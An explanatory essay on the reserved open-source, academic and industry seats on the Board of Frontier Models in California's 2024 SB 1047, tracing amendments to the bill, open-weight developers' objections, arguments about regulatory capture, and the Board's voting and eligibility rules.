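# The open-source, academic and industry seats on SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models

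## The bill, the Board and its seats, June to September 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate a day later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's aim as preventing "the potential catastrophic harms that many experts have warned of". The bill used the term "critical harm" for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

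The bill placed duties on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined the basic covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

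The bill made the state Attorney General responsible for enforcement and required developers to report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not require developers to get a licence.

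Much of the argument over the bill concerned open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine its outputs. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Such models were mostly called "open source", both in the bill and by its critics. One common way to modify them is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on additional data.

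Regulatory capture is the bending of a regulator's decisions towards a private interest, usually that of the firms it regulates. The term is relevant here because of the Board of Frontier Models, which the bill would have set up inside state government. The bill would have reserved seats on the Board for people from named groups or fields, including the open-source community, academia and the AI industry.

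### How the Board arose

The bill provided for a regulatory office months before anyone proposed a board. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, already listed a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. By early June this entity was the Frontier Model Division, a new office within the Department of Technology, which supervises the state's own computer projects. The Division was to review developers' certifications, issue guidance and run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. It could not change which models the law covered, because the bill itself set the threshold of 10^26 operations.

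The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this in June. *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, set out amendments that gave the Division two new powers. From 2027 the Division would revise the compute thresholds each year by regulation. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor to use or release a covered model.

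The committee thought the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations might prove too high or too low. The most advanced models of the day had used roughly 10^25, and the committee found it conceivable that a future model of that size could cause critical harm. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The committee also thought models at 10^26 might prove harmless, and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously if models a thousand times larger existed.

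The second threshold, for fine-tuning, troubled the committee more. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become the developer of a new covered model and take on a developer's duties. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible. The committee doubted that any developer could answer for a model's safety through additional training of nearly a third of the original amount. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A change in behaviour is much less than a new ability to cause mass casualties, so the comparison proves less than it seems to, but it explains why the committee wanted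 someone to be able to change the threshold.

The committee reasoned that the two new powers would let the Division decide both who fell under the law and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency, and placed a five-member Board over the Division as a check. The purpose was "proper transparency, accountability, and public participation". In setting the seats, the committee hoped that "building various perspectives into the leadership of the Board" would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

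The committee's 36-page analysis contains no other reasoning on the seats, and it leaves unclear whose bias the committee had in mind. The committee may have meant pressure from AI companies, since the analysis opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". But if that had been its only worry, it probably would not have started by giving the industry a seat. The wording fits overreach by the Division's own staff at least as well, because the industry and the open-source community were the most likely to complain of it. The committee also knew that the design was unfinished, as Wiener had agreed to keep working on points that included "fleshing out the structure and responsibilities of the Board".

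The amended bill appeared in print on 20 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The next version, on 3 July, removed one of the two powers that had prompted the Board, the Division's power to accredit auditors. That version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required yearly audits from 2028, but the Division would only publish guidance on how to audit well. The Board and its five seats did not change.

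### Five seats, then nine

The larger change came in August, when Wiener's amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division after lobbying that included complaints of "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments gave the Division's three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They kept the Board, which had been meant to supervise the Division, and expanded it from five members to nine. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill.

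These amendments were added to the printed bill on 19 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that a later version, dated 22 August, already contained the Board's new power to approve the Agency's regulations. The enrolled text, the final form that goes to the Governor, is dated 3 September.

| | Texts of 20 June and 3 July | Enrolled text, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
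| Members | 5 | 9 |
| Open-source community | 1 member; Governor appoints, Senate confirms | 1 member; Governor appoints, Senate confirms |
| AI industry | 1 member; Governor appoints, Senate confirms | 1 member; Governor appoints, Senate confirms |
| Academia | 1 member from any field; Governor appoints, Senate confirms | 2 academics with expertise in AI; Speaker of the Assembly appoints, no confirmation |
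| Risk experts | None | 3 members, one each for weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and cybersecurity of critical infrastructure; Governor appoints, Senate confirms |
| Seats without a stated field | 2 members; Speaker appoints one, Senate Rules Committee the other; no confirmation | 2 members; Senate Rules Committee appoints both, no confirmation |
| Who writes the regulations and guidance | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency |
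| Power of the Board | Direct supervision of the Division | Approval or refusal of the Agency's regulations and guidance |

The open-source and industry seats did not change over the summer, but the Board grew from five members to nine, so each became a smaller share of it. Academia went from one seat to two. In June the Governor would have appointed an academic from any field, subject to Senate approval, but by September the Speaker alone would appoint two, both of whom had to know AI. In exchange, the Speaker lost the only seat open to anyone. The Governor would have appointed a majority of the members under either plan, three of five and then five of nine, and could also appoint the Board's executive officer, its administrative head, with the Senate's consent.

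The bill never defined who counted as a member of "the open-source community." The July text defined an open-source AI model as one that is freely available and that people may freely modify and redistribute, but the enrolled text dropped that definition without replacing it. A volunteer who maintains a software library or a professor who publishes small models could have qualified. Going by the seat's name alone, an employee of a large company that gives away its model weights could have qualified too, although the enrolled text added independence rules for all members that would have limited who was eligible. The Governor would have chosen the member, with the Senate's vote as the only check.

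### From supervising an office to approving rules

The June and July texts gave the Board only one vague power, "direct supervision" of the Division, which the privacy committee took to mean that the Board would "supervise and direct" it. The specific tasks all belonged to the Division, and the July text listed twelve. Besides revising the thresholds and issuing guidance, the Division would read developers' yearly certifications and publish a summary of the findings, publish anonymised reports of safety incidents, charge fees, propose jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill, and describe what sort of AI event might amount to a state of emergency. It would also advise the Attorney General on potential violations, so the Board's industry member would have helped direct the staff who advised on which AI companies might have broken the law.

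The open-source community had a second way to influence policy at this stage. The Division was to appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI, which would write guidelines for testing models too weak to cause critical harm, advise the Legislature on incentives such as tax credits, and advise the Division on policy. (Because of a layout error, the summary at the front of the June analysis also lists fee-setting and the yearly revision of the thresholds under this committee. The amendments printed in the same document assign both to the Division.) The Division and the advisory committee were both removed from the bill in August. That left the seat on the Board and the Agency's duty to consider input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community when it wrote regulations.

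Most of the Division's other work either passed to the Attorney General, who would now receive the yearly statements of compliance and the incident reports, or vanished, as the fees and the jury instructions did. The Government Operations Agency took over three tasks, each due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that:

- regulations to update the compute thresholds for training and for fine-tuning;
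- regulations that set binding requirements for audits, where the July text had offered only guidance;
- guidance on how developers should prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

None of this could take effect until the Board approved it. Calvin described the Board as remaining "to oversee the work" of the Agency, but the enrolled text gave it less power than that. The power to initiate regulations had moved to the Agency, and the Board could only approve or refuse what the Agency sent. It could not draft or rewrite a regulation, or make the Agency take up a subject. It had no part in the Attorney General's lawsuits and no say over any particular model. A body whose consent is necessary can often bargain for changes, so the members' influence might have gone somewhat beyond a yes or a no.

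A refusal by the Board would have mattered least for the safety guidance. The bill told developers to consider the Agency's guidance alongside industry practice and the publications of federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so they would still have had plenty to consult without it. Refusing the audit regulations would have mattered more. The statute itself required yearly audits from 2026, so these would have gone ahead, but auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow instead of binding rules.

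If the Agency adopted no regulation before 2027, the bill kept the original thresholds in force until it did. The Board's approval came after the Agency "adopts" a regulation but before the regulation took effect, so neither clause covered a regulation that the Agency had adopted and the Board had refused. Presumably a court would have kept the original thresholds in force. On that reading, a refusal would always have left the existing thresholds in place, whether the Agency wanted to raise or lower them. Delay would have had the same effect, since the bill set no deadline for the Board's answer.

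There was also less to decide about the main threshold, 10^26 operations, than the committee's discussion in June implies, because the power to change it was largely a power to raise it and exempt models. A covered model had to meet both that threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, which neither the Division nor the Agency could change. Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, told the committee that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to develop. If that much computing did cost about $100 million, most models well below 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered, and lowering the compute threshold would have added few of them. Falling computing prices would have reduced that number further. The committee recognized part of this, noting that the Legislature itself might one day have to revise the cost figure.

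The fine-tuning threshold, by contrast, had no cost test attached in the June and July texts, so the Division, under the Board's supervision, could have lowered it as far as it thought the evidence allowed. Each reduction would have imposed the full set of developer duties on more of the people who adapt other developers' covered models. For anyone who built on open weights, a seat on the first Board would have mattered most in this decision. The August amendments removed much of that discretion by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning and giving no agency the power to change that sum.

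## What open-weight developers feared, and which amendments answered them

The $10 million exemption for fine-tuning was one of several changes that Wiener made for open-weight developers. These developers had several distinct fears, though in public they often combined them into the single charge that SB 1047 would ban open source. They feared that they might have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, or be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. They distrusted the new regulator. Many also suspected that large companies with closed models, whose weights are private, would use the law against open rivals. The amendments almost completely resolved the fear about shutdowns but only partly resolved the others.

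### Shutting down other people's copies

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. An open-weight developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to do that would have made lawful release impossible. The early June version of the bill applied the duty to copies in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for models obtained under standard licences. The California Chamber of Commerce called these exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient, in comments quoted in the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

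On 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced the model. The June amendments put this into the text by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee added that a developer could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware, so downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

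The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in open-source AI developers, still objected in a letter of 2 August. It pointed out that the words about control applied only to derivatives, and concluded that developers would need a kill switch for the covered model itself wherever it was. The grammar supports this reading, but the amended bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so developers would not have needed a kill switch for copies outside their control, such as one on a stranger's computer.

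The firm had better grounds to worry that the Attorney General might get a court order to shut down or delete a model that other businesses depended on. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies, though courts could still issue injunctions.

### Answering for other people's modifications

The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, illustrated this fear in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) by comparing a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or build motors too small to be useful. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, similarly argued in a letter to Wiener on 8 August that the developer of a word processor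 cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

Anthropic, which develops closed models, used a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to take part in an attack, and Anthropic thought developers therefore had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

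Ng had already pointed out that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning the refusals out of an open model. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for closed models than for open ones. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in an open model and anyone can remove the safeguards, the surest precaution is to withhold the weights, which is what open-weight developers feared the law would require.

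Jeremy Howard, who had co-developed an early method for fine-tuning language models, published *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) the day before the June committee hearing. The article showed how little fine-tuning it took to change a model. Its main example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model that repeated its government's positions on Taiwan and on the detention camps in Xinjiang. A modified version called Dolphin gave entirely different answers after fine-tuning that took about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Wiener was then proposing that the original developer stay responsible for a model unless someone else's fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computation, so Qwen's developers would have been responsible for Dolphin.

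Although the example concerns answers about Taiwan rather than weapons, it is relevant to the bill because developers also use training to make models refuse dangerous requests.

Howard wanted the law to regulate deployment (running a system that uses a model) but not release (giving out the weights). Large companies such as OpenAI mostly deploy models without releasing them, so rules on release would fall almost entirely on open developers. The proposal would work for businesses that deploy models in public, but it would do much less about someone who downloads the weights to build a weapon and does not intend to obey deployment rules.

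The June amendments replaced the 25 percent rule with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, Wiener added the $10 million floor and a rule that only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. That rule mattered because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had.

Both August changes protected people who adapt models, but the $10 million floor would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, already well above the floor. The floor would have mattered later if computing became cheaper or the Government Operations Agency lowered the compute threshold.

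The floor did nothing for the developer who had released the original weights, because that developer stayed responsible for every version that fell below it. Two other August amendments addressed this problem:

- The original developer would be liable only for harm that the model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the case of a malicious actor who could have made a dangerous model just as easily from scratch. But a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, and few malicious actors could have made one from scratch, so the amendment would probably have excused few developers.
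- Developers now had to take "reasonable care" where they had previously had to provide "reasonable assurance". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had complained a week earlier that the old phrase was open-ended, since the bill said only that it did not mean certainty. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, so courts would have had many earlier cases to go by.

That left the question of future open models large enough to be covered. Wiener (2024) pointed out on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, a coalition accepted that the bill would ban no existing open model but expected a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". In the letter of 20 May, Wiener committed only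 to protecting open-sourcing "in the vast majority of cases", and the remaining cases were presumably the models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Wiener and the critics disagreed about whether the state should ever stop a release, and rewording the bill could not have settled that.

### A regulator with too much discretion

The June amendments made this fear worse, because they gave the Frontier Model Division the power to revise the compute thresholds. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to the Division's "broad latitude". They mainly feared that it would leave the thresholds unchanged as computing became cheaper, until start-ups and universities crossed them. They asked for a legal duty to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with academia, civil society, businesses and the open-source community.

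Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated when it complained of "unchecked discretion" and said the bill put no guardrails on the process. The Division would have had to follow scientific literature and widely accepted standards and target the models that posed the greatest risk, and it could not have changed the $100 million cost test. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. But their developers had used that much computation to train them from scratch, so these examples did not show that anyone was fine-tuning on such a scale.

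Ng's version of the complaint was more accurate. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) warned that the Division could "arbitrarily change" the fine-tuning threshold until small teams had to hire auditors. This could have happened, because the threshold had no cost test at that stage.

Anthropic made the fullest case for abolishing the regulator. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it offered to support the bill if the Legislature adopted a long list of changes. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to set standards. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that an agency with no experience of developing frontier models might get the rules wrong and, "depending on its opinions or political agenda",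 might also harm start-ups and independent developers.

Instead of standards, Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own safety protocols, and that the state penalise companies that failed to do so or lied about their protocols. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in whether the company was liable.

In its letter, Anthropic therefore asked the Legislature to "eliminate the Frontier Model Division (Section 11547.6)". That section also provided for the Board of Frontier Models and the advisory committee on open-source AI. Taken literally, the request would have removed the open-source seat too, but Anthropic mentioned neither body and may have meant only the Division. It wanted the Government Operations Agency to have only the power to raise the threshold for covered models after public notice and comment, which would have left a board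 little to supervise.

Anthropic also proposed exempting fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted the $10 million threshold but left out the percentage. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's version would have exempted fine-tuning that cost less than $100 million.

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom, and called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still objected that some of the Division's powers had passed to the Government Operations Agency, which could now write binding requirements for auditors. The auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely defined duty of reasonable care, so the Agency might influence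 what developers had to do before any harm occurred through its requirements for the audits.

Anthropic expected these burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint. It did not mention the Board.

### The open-source seat and the advisory committee

Wiener gave his clearest account of the seat's purpose in his letter of 1 July. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had campaigned against the bill in June. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), Y Combinator warned that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition". In the letter, Wiener answered the claim that the bill might work as a ban on open-source development by listing what it did for open source. The list included the limit on shutdowns, a new advisory council to "advocate for" open-source AI, a seat on the Board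 for a member of the open-source community, and a duty on the Division to seek that community's views when it wrote regulations.

The council was the advisory committee on open-source AI, which was in the bill before the June amendments created the Board. Wiener's description was generous, since the committee's role in the bill was to issue guidelines and give advice, with no mention of advocacy.

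Andreessen Horowitz replied that the committee could only do harm. Every covered model already had to meet the bill's requirements, so guidelines for open models could add requirements but not remove any. Courts also often use official guidelines to judge whether someone acted reasonably. The firm imagined the Attorney General suing an open-source developer who had followed every rule except the guidelines. That was unlikely, because the guidelines were for models unable to cause critical harm, and the bill would not have covered most of those. The guidelines might still have come up in ordinary negligence cases.

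The open-source organisations showed little interest in the seat. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face did not mention the Board in their letter, though it came seven weeks after the Board first appeared in print. They asked for consultation, clearer duties and a broader definition of open-source AI. The definition then in the bill excluded the many models that developers release with legal or technical restrictions.

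When Wiener deleted the Division in August, the bill also lost the advisory committee, because the Division was to appoint it. The open-source seat survived because it belonged to the Board. Open-source developers lost a committee devoted to their concerns but kept one of the Board's nine votes, which carried more formal power than the committee's advice.

Calvin's overview, written for one of the bill's sponsors, does not mention the loss of the committee. Its "Open-source" section covers the $10 million floor, the rule that only a person's own fine-tuning counts, and the transfer of CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to the University of California. Under "Regulatory Body", Calvin mentions the Board's new risk experts but not its open-source member.

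The sponsors' case to open-source developers was therefore based mainly on limits written into the bill. Those limits would have protected anyone below the $10 million threshold regardless of who sat on the Board, a firmer guarantee than one of the Board's nine votes. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised Wiener's answer to open-source critics, giving as examples the $10 million threshold and the limit to models "controlled by the developer".

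### The charge of regulatory capture

The suspicion that large companies were behind the bill predated the Board. On 12 June, the Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* warned of "corporate capture" and of established companies that "weaponize regulation against open-source challengers". *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, described a more modest version, in which large developers can afford to comply and small ones cannot. It called this a common complaint about technology regulation and gave more weight to the bill's direct effect on large open-weight releases.

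Other critics made related arguments without using the term. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that certification would handicap open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech", because large companies already had lawyers. The Nation (2024) reported a broader worry from Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which releases open-weight models. He asked in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry".

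In the summer, while the Board still had five members, Ng called it "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". Ng argued that companies hostile to open source would lobby for requirements that were more expensive to meet, and that open-source contributors without revenue could not pay for lobbyists, auditors or lawyers. Ng did not mention that one of the five members would come from the open-source community. The August amendments addressed this particular concern, because neither the Board nor the Agency could have lowered the $10 million floor in response to lobbying.

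In reply to critics who described the bill as a plot by large AI companies, supporters such as the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed it. Meta's opposition proves little, because Meta was a large open-weight developer. The opposition of OpenAI and Google is better evidence that the leading closed developers did not expect to gain from the bill. Anthropic's July letter is also evidence against the theory, because it asked for the regulator to be abolished. The same companies might still have tried to influence the regulator once it existed.

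Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the industry had already captured the bill. In *California SB 1047*, published on 23 August 2024, they wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

The August changes did not satisfy the open-source critics either. The AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and university laboratories, repeated in a statement on the possible veto that the bill would burden open development and increase reliance on closed systems. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August. They welcomed several of the amendments but still expected the bill to push developers towards closed models. Supporters often defended the bill by saying that only a few large companies would have to comply,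 but Lofgren and Eshoo saw "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power".

If they were right, the exemptions for small developers, which eased the bill's burden on open-source projects, also left the large companies as the only ones with a strong reason to follow the Agency's and the Board's work closely. A member from the open-source community might then have been useful for bringing a different interest into the process.

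The idea that the open-source seat was a safeguard against regulatory capture is a later interpretation, which does not appear in Wiener's two letters, the committee's analysis or Calvin's overview. The committee came closest when it expressed hope of keeping the Division free of bias. Wiener presented the seat as recognition of open source's importance to the economy.

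## Whether reserved seats guard against capture or invite it

The reserved seats would have affected how easily a private interest could capture the Board. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues say regulatory capture occurs when a policy goes against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. By that definition, a board with an industry member is captured only if industry influence leads it to make a rule that goes against the public interest.

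### The arguments on each side

One argument for reserved seats is that they bring in knowledge regulators lack. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better understanding of the companies. The Board would have needed this help because it had limited access to information. Developers would have had to show the Attorney General their unredacted safety protocols and audit reports on request, but the bill gave the Board no similar right. Its members would have relied on what they already knew and what the Government Operations Agency told them. A member who had fine-tuned large models could have told the others whether a proposed threshold was practical.

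A vote also gives a group more power than consultation does. The Agency had to take the open-source community's input into account, but it could then carry on as before. Written comments also favour whoever can pay people to write them. When the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's data-protection regulator, drafted rules on automated decisions, businesses and their representatives accounted for 90 percent of the early comments, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. Ng had complained that open-source contributors could not afford lobbyists. That is a reason to want an open-source seat, which would have given them a vote without their having to hire lobbyists.

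The main objection is that experts have interests of their own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies who supply it "are not disinterested". An industry seat could make this dependence permanent. Even an honest industry member could mislead the others, since someone who has spent a career in AI companies probably shares many of the companies' assumptions about what is practical. Wei and colleagues call this kind of influence cultural capture.

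*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator is in danger from other groups besides AI companies. Established groups such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry also have reasons to influence the regulator, because AI threatens their income. Two of the Board's nine seats had no stated field, so the Senate Rules Committee could have appointed someone from one of these groups.

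Open-source developers might have had the opposite worry, that their seat was a token. The other members could outvote their representative every time, while the state could point to the seat as proof that it had listened. Wiener was already citing the seat in reply to open-source critics before it could be filled.

The two objections are that one vote in nine is worthless to open-source developers and that it is enough for the AI industry to take over the Board. Both can be right only if the industry member's influence comes from something besides the vote, such as technical authority or outside lobbyists.

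### What one vote was worth

In the June text, the open-source, industry and academic members had three of the five votes, a majority if they agreed. In the final text, they had four of nine and needed one more vote for a majority. The open-source member's share of the vote fell from 20 percent to 11 percent.

The open-source member's chance of deciding a close vote fell less steeply. Suppose everyone attends and each of the other members is equally likely to vote yes or no. The open-source member decides the result whenever the others tie. Four other members can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are ties (37.5 percent). Eight can vote in 256 ways, 70 of which are ties (about 27 percent). Real members do not vote at random, and five people chosen by the same Governor would probably agree more often than this, but one vote on a board of nine still carries some influence.

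The bill set no quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) or voting rule for the Board, so California's general rule would have applied. Under section 12 of the Civil Code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a power that a law gives jointly to three or more officers belongs to a majority of them unless the law provides otherwise. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 10-901* (2011) applied this rule to a state council with 31 seats. The council needed 16 members for a quorum, and a majority of those 16, or nine votes, could bind the council. By the same calculation, the Board would have needed five members for a quorum and at least three votes to approve a regulation.

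A Court of Appeal reached a similar result for the State Water Resources Control Board. *How many board members are required to take action* (2015) explains that the court held a majority of a quorum was enough, with one judge dissenting. The Legislature can require more. Public.Law's *Public Resources Code section 736* sets a quorum of five for another state board but requires a majority of the total authorised membership to adopt certain regulations. A similar clause in SB 1047 would have required five votes for approval, however many members attended.

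Without it, attendance could have mattered more than the balance of seats. At a meeting of five, the three risk experts could have approved a lower threshold while the open-source and industry members were both absent. The Attorney General considered quorums especially important where members speak for a particular constituency, but a quorum of five would not have guaranteed that any one constituency was present. The Board could have set a higher quorum in its bylaws, but not a lower one.

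Vacant seats count towards the total from which the quorum is calculated, so the Governor could have stopped the Board from approving anything simply by not filling the five seats under the Governor's control. The other four members would have been too few for a quorum. If the Governor had filled those seats, the five appointees could have formed a quorum on their own and outvoted the other four members.

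### Who could have held the seats

The California Legislature's final text required members to be free of direct and indirect external influence and not to "seek or take instructions from another". It also barred them from having an occupation incompatible with their duties or a financial interest, when appointed or later, in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board".

Strictly speaking, the Board regulated nobody, because the Agency wrote the regulations and the Attorney General enforced the law. A court would presumably still have applied the phrase at least to developers of covered models, and perhaps to their auditors, who had to follow the Agency's regulations. The bill did not define a financial interest either, but a salary or shares would surely have counted.

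On that reading, nobody who worked for a covered developer or owned its shares could have taken the industry seat. The Governor would have had to choose someone like a former employee who had sold their shares, the founder of a start-up too small to be covered, or a manager at a company that built products on other developers' models. The bill required no gap between leaving a covered developer and joining the Board.

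In 2025, Newsom appointed Jill Hamer to the privacy agency's board (Governor of California, 2025). She had been general manager of data privacy at the company Logic20/20 until 2022. Her appointment illustrates the kind of candidate who would have been available for the Board of Frontier Models.

The financial-interest rule weakened both the case for the industry seat and the case against it. It would have kept current employees of the largest AI companies off the Board, but those employees knew the most about training frontier models. A former employee's knowledge would soon have become outdated. A start-up founder might have depended on a large developer's models or hoped to sell the start-up to that developer. The financial-interest rule would not clearly have excluded such a founder, though the rule against external influence might have.

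The same rules applied to the open-source seat. If Meta had trained a covered model, its employees would have been ineligible because of their salaries, even if they worked only on open-weight models. If Meta had stayed below the thresholds, an employee could have passed the financial test but would still have had to vote independently of Meta. A former employee without Meta shares could have qualified in either case. So could someone from EleutherAI or Hugging Face, as long as their organisation was not regulated.

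The open-source community could not nominate or reject candidates for its seat. The member would have brought experience of open-source work but could not have acted as the community's delegate, because the ban on taking instructions made no exception for the community.

The two academic seats may have been easier for companies to influence than the industry seat. The bill would have barred a professor who drew a salary from a covered developer, but it was less clear about one whose laboratory relied on a developer's grants or computing power. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes how AI companies build such ties through joint grants, sponsored doctoral programmes and posts that combine a company salary with a university affiliation. The other members might also have been less wary of a professor than of someone who openly came from industry.

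SB 1047's rules closely resemble those for the California Privacy Protection Agency's five-member board. Under that agency's *Board Handbook* (2024), members must likewise stay free of external influence and take no instructions. They serve for at most eight consecutive years and "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, as members of the Board of Frontier Models would have. This means the appointing official can dismiss them at any time. SB 1047 required the Senate to confirm the open-source and industry members, but the Governor could have dismissed them without asking the Senate.

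Unlike SB 1047's board, the privacy board reserves no seats for industry or any other group, and every member needs relevant skills, particularly in privacy and technology. For a year after leaving, former members cannot work for a business that faced enforcement under the privacy law during their term or in the five years before their appointment. For two years, they cannot accept payment to represent anyone in a matter before the agency. SB 1047 had no such limits of its own, so the industry member could have voted on a threshold with a future employer in mind.

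### An example: lowering the threshold to 10^25

Suppose that in 2027 the Agency proposed to lower the main compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. It could have cited the European Union's threshold, since the bill required it to reflect widely accepted international standards. Suppose also that one company planned to spend $150 million training an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and that another planned to spend $8 million fine-tuning it.

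If the Board had refused, the threshold would presumably have stayed at 10^26. The model would have used half that amount, and neither company would have had any duties as a developer under the bill.

If the Board approved, the model would have exceeded both the new compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Its developer would have had all the duties, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit. A violation that caused harm could have cost up to $15 million in civil penalties, or up to $45 million for a repeat. Testing would have been hardest for an open-weight developer, because it had to account for what others might do to the model after release.

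The company that fine-tuned the model would not have become a developer in either case, because it spent less than the $10 million floor. At the price in this example, $8 million buys about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. But neither limit obliged the first company to publish its weights. If it had decided that open release was now too risky, the second company would have had nothing to fine-tune.

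It is harder to say who was responsible for the fine-tuned version. The bill was apparently meant to leave responsibility with the original developer, but its definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, the $8 million version was therefore neither a new covered model nor a derivative of one. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have corrected it because the bill was to be read liberally to serve its purposes.

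The example also works only if the model was expensive to train. At about $100 million per 10^26 operations, the same training would have cost only $50 million, too little for the law to cover the model whatever the Board decided.

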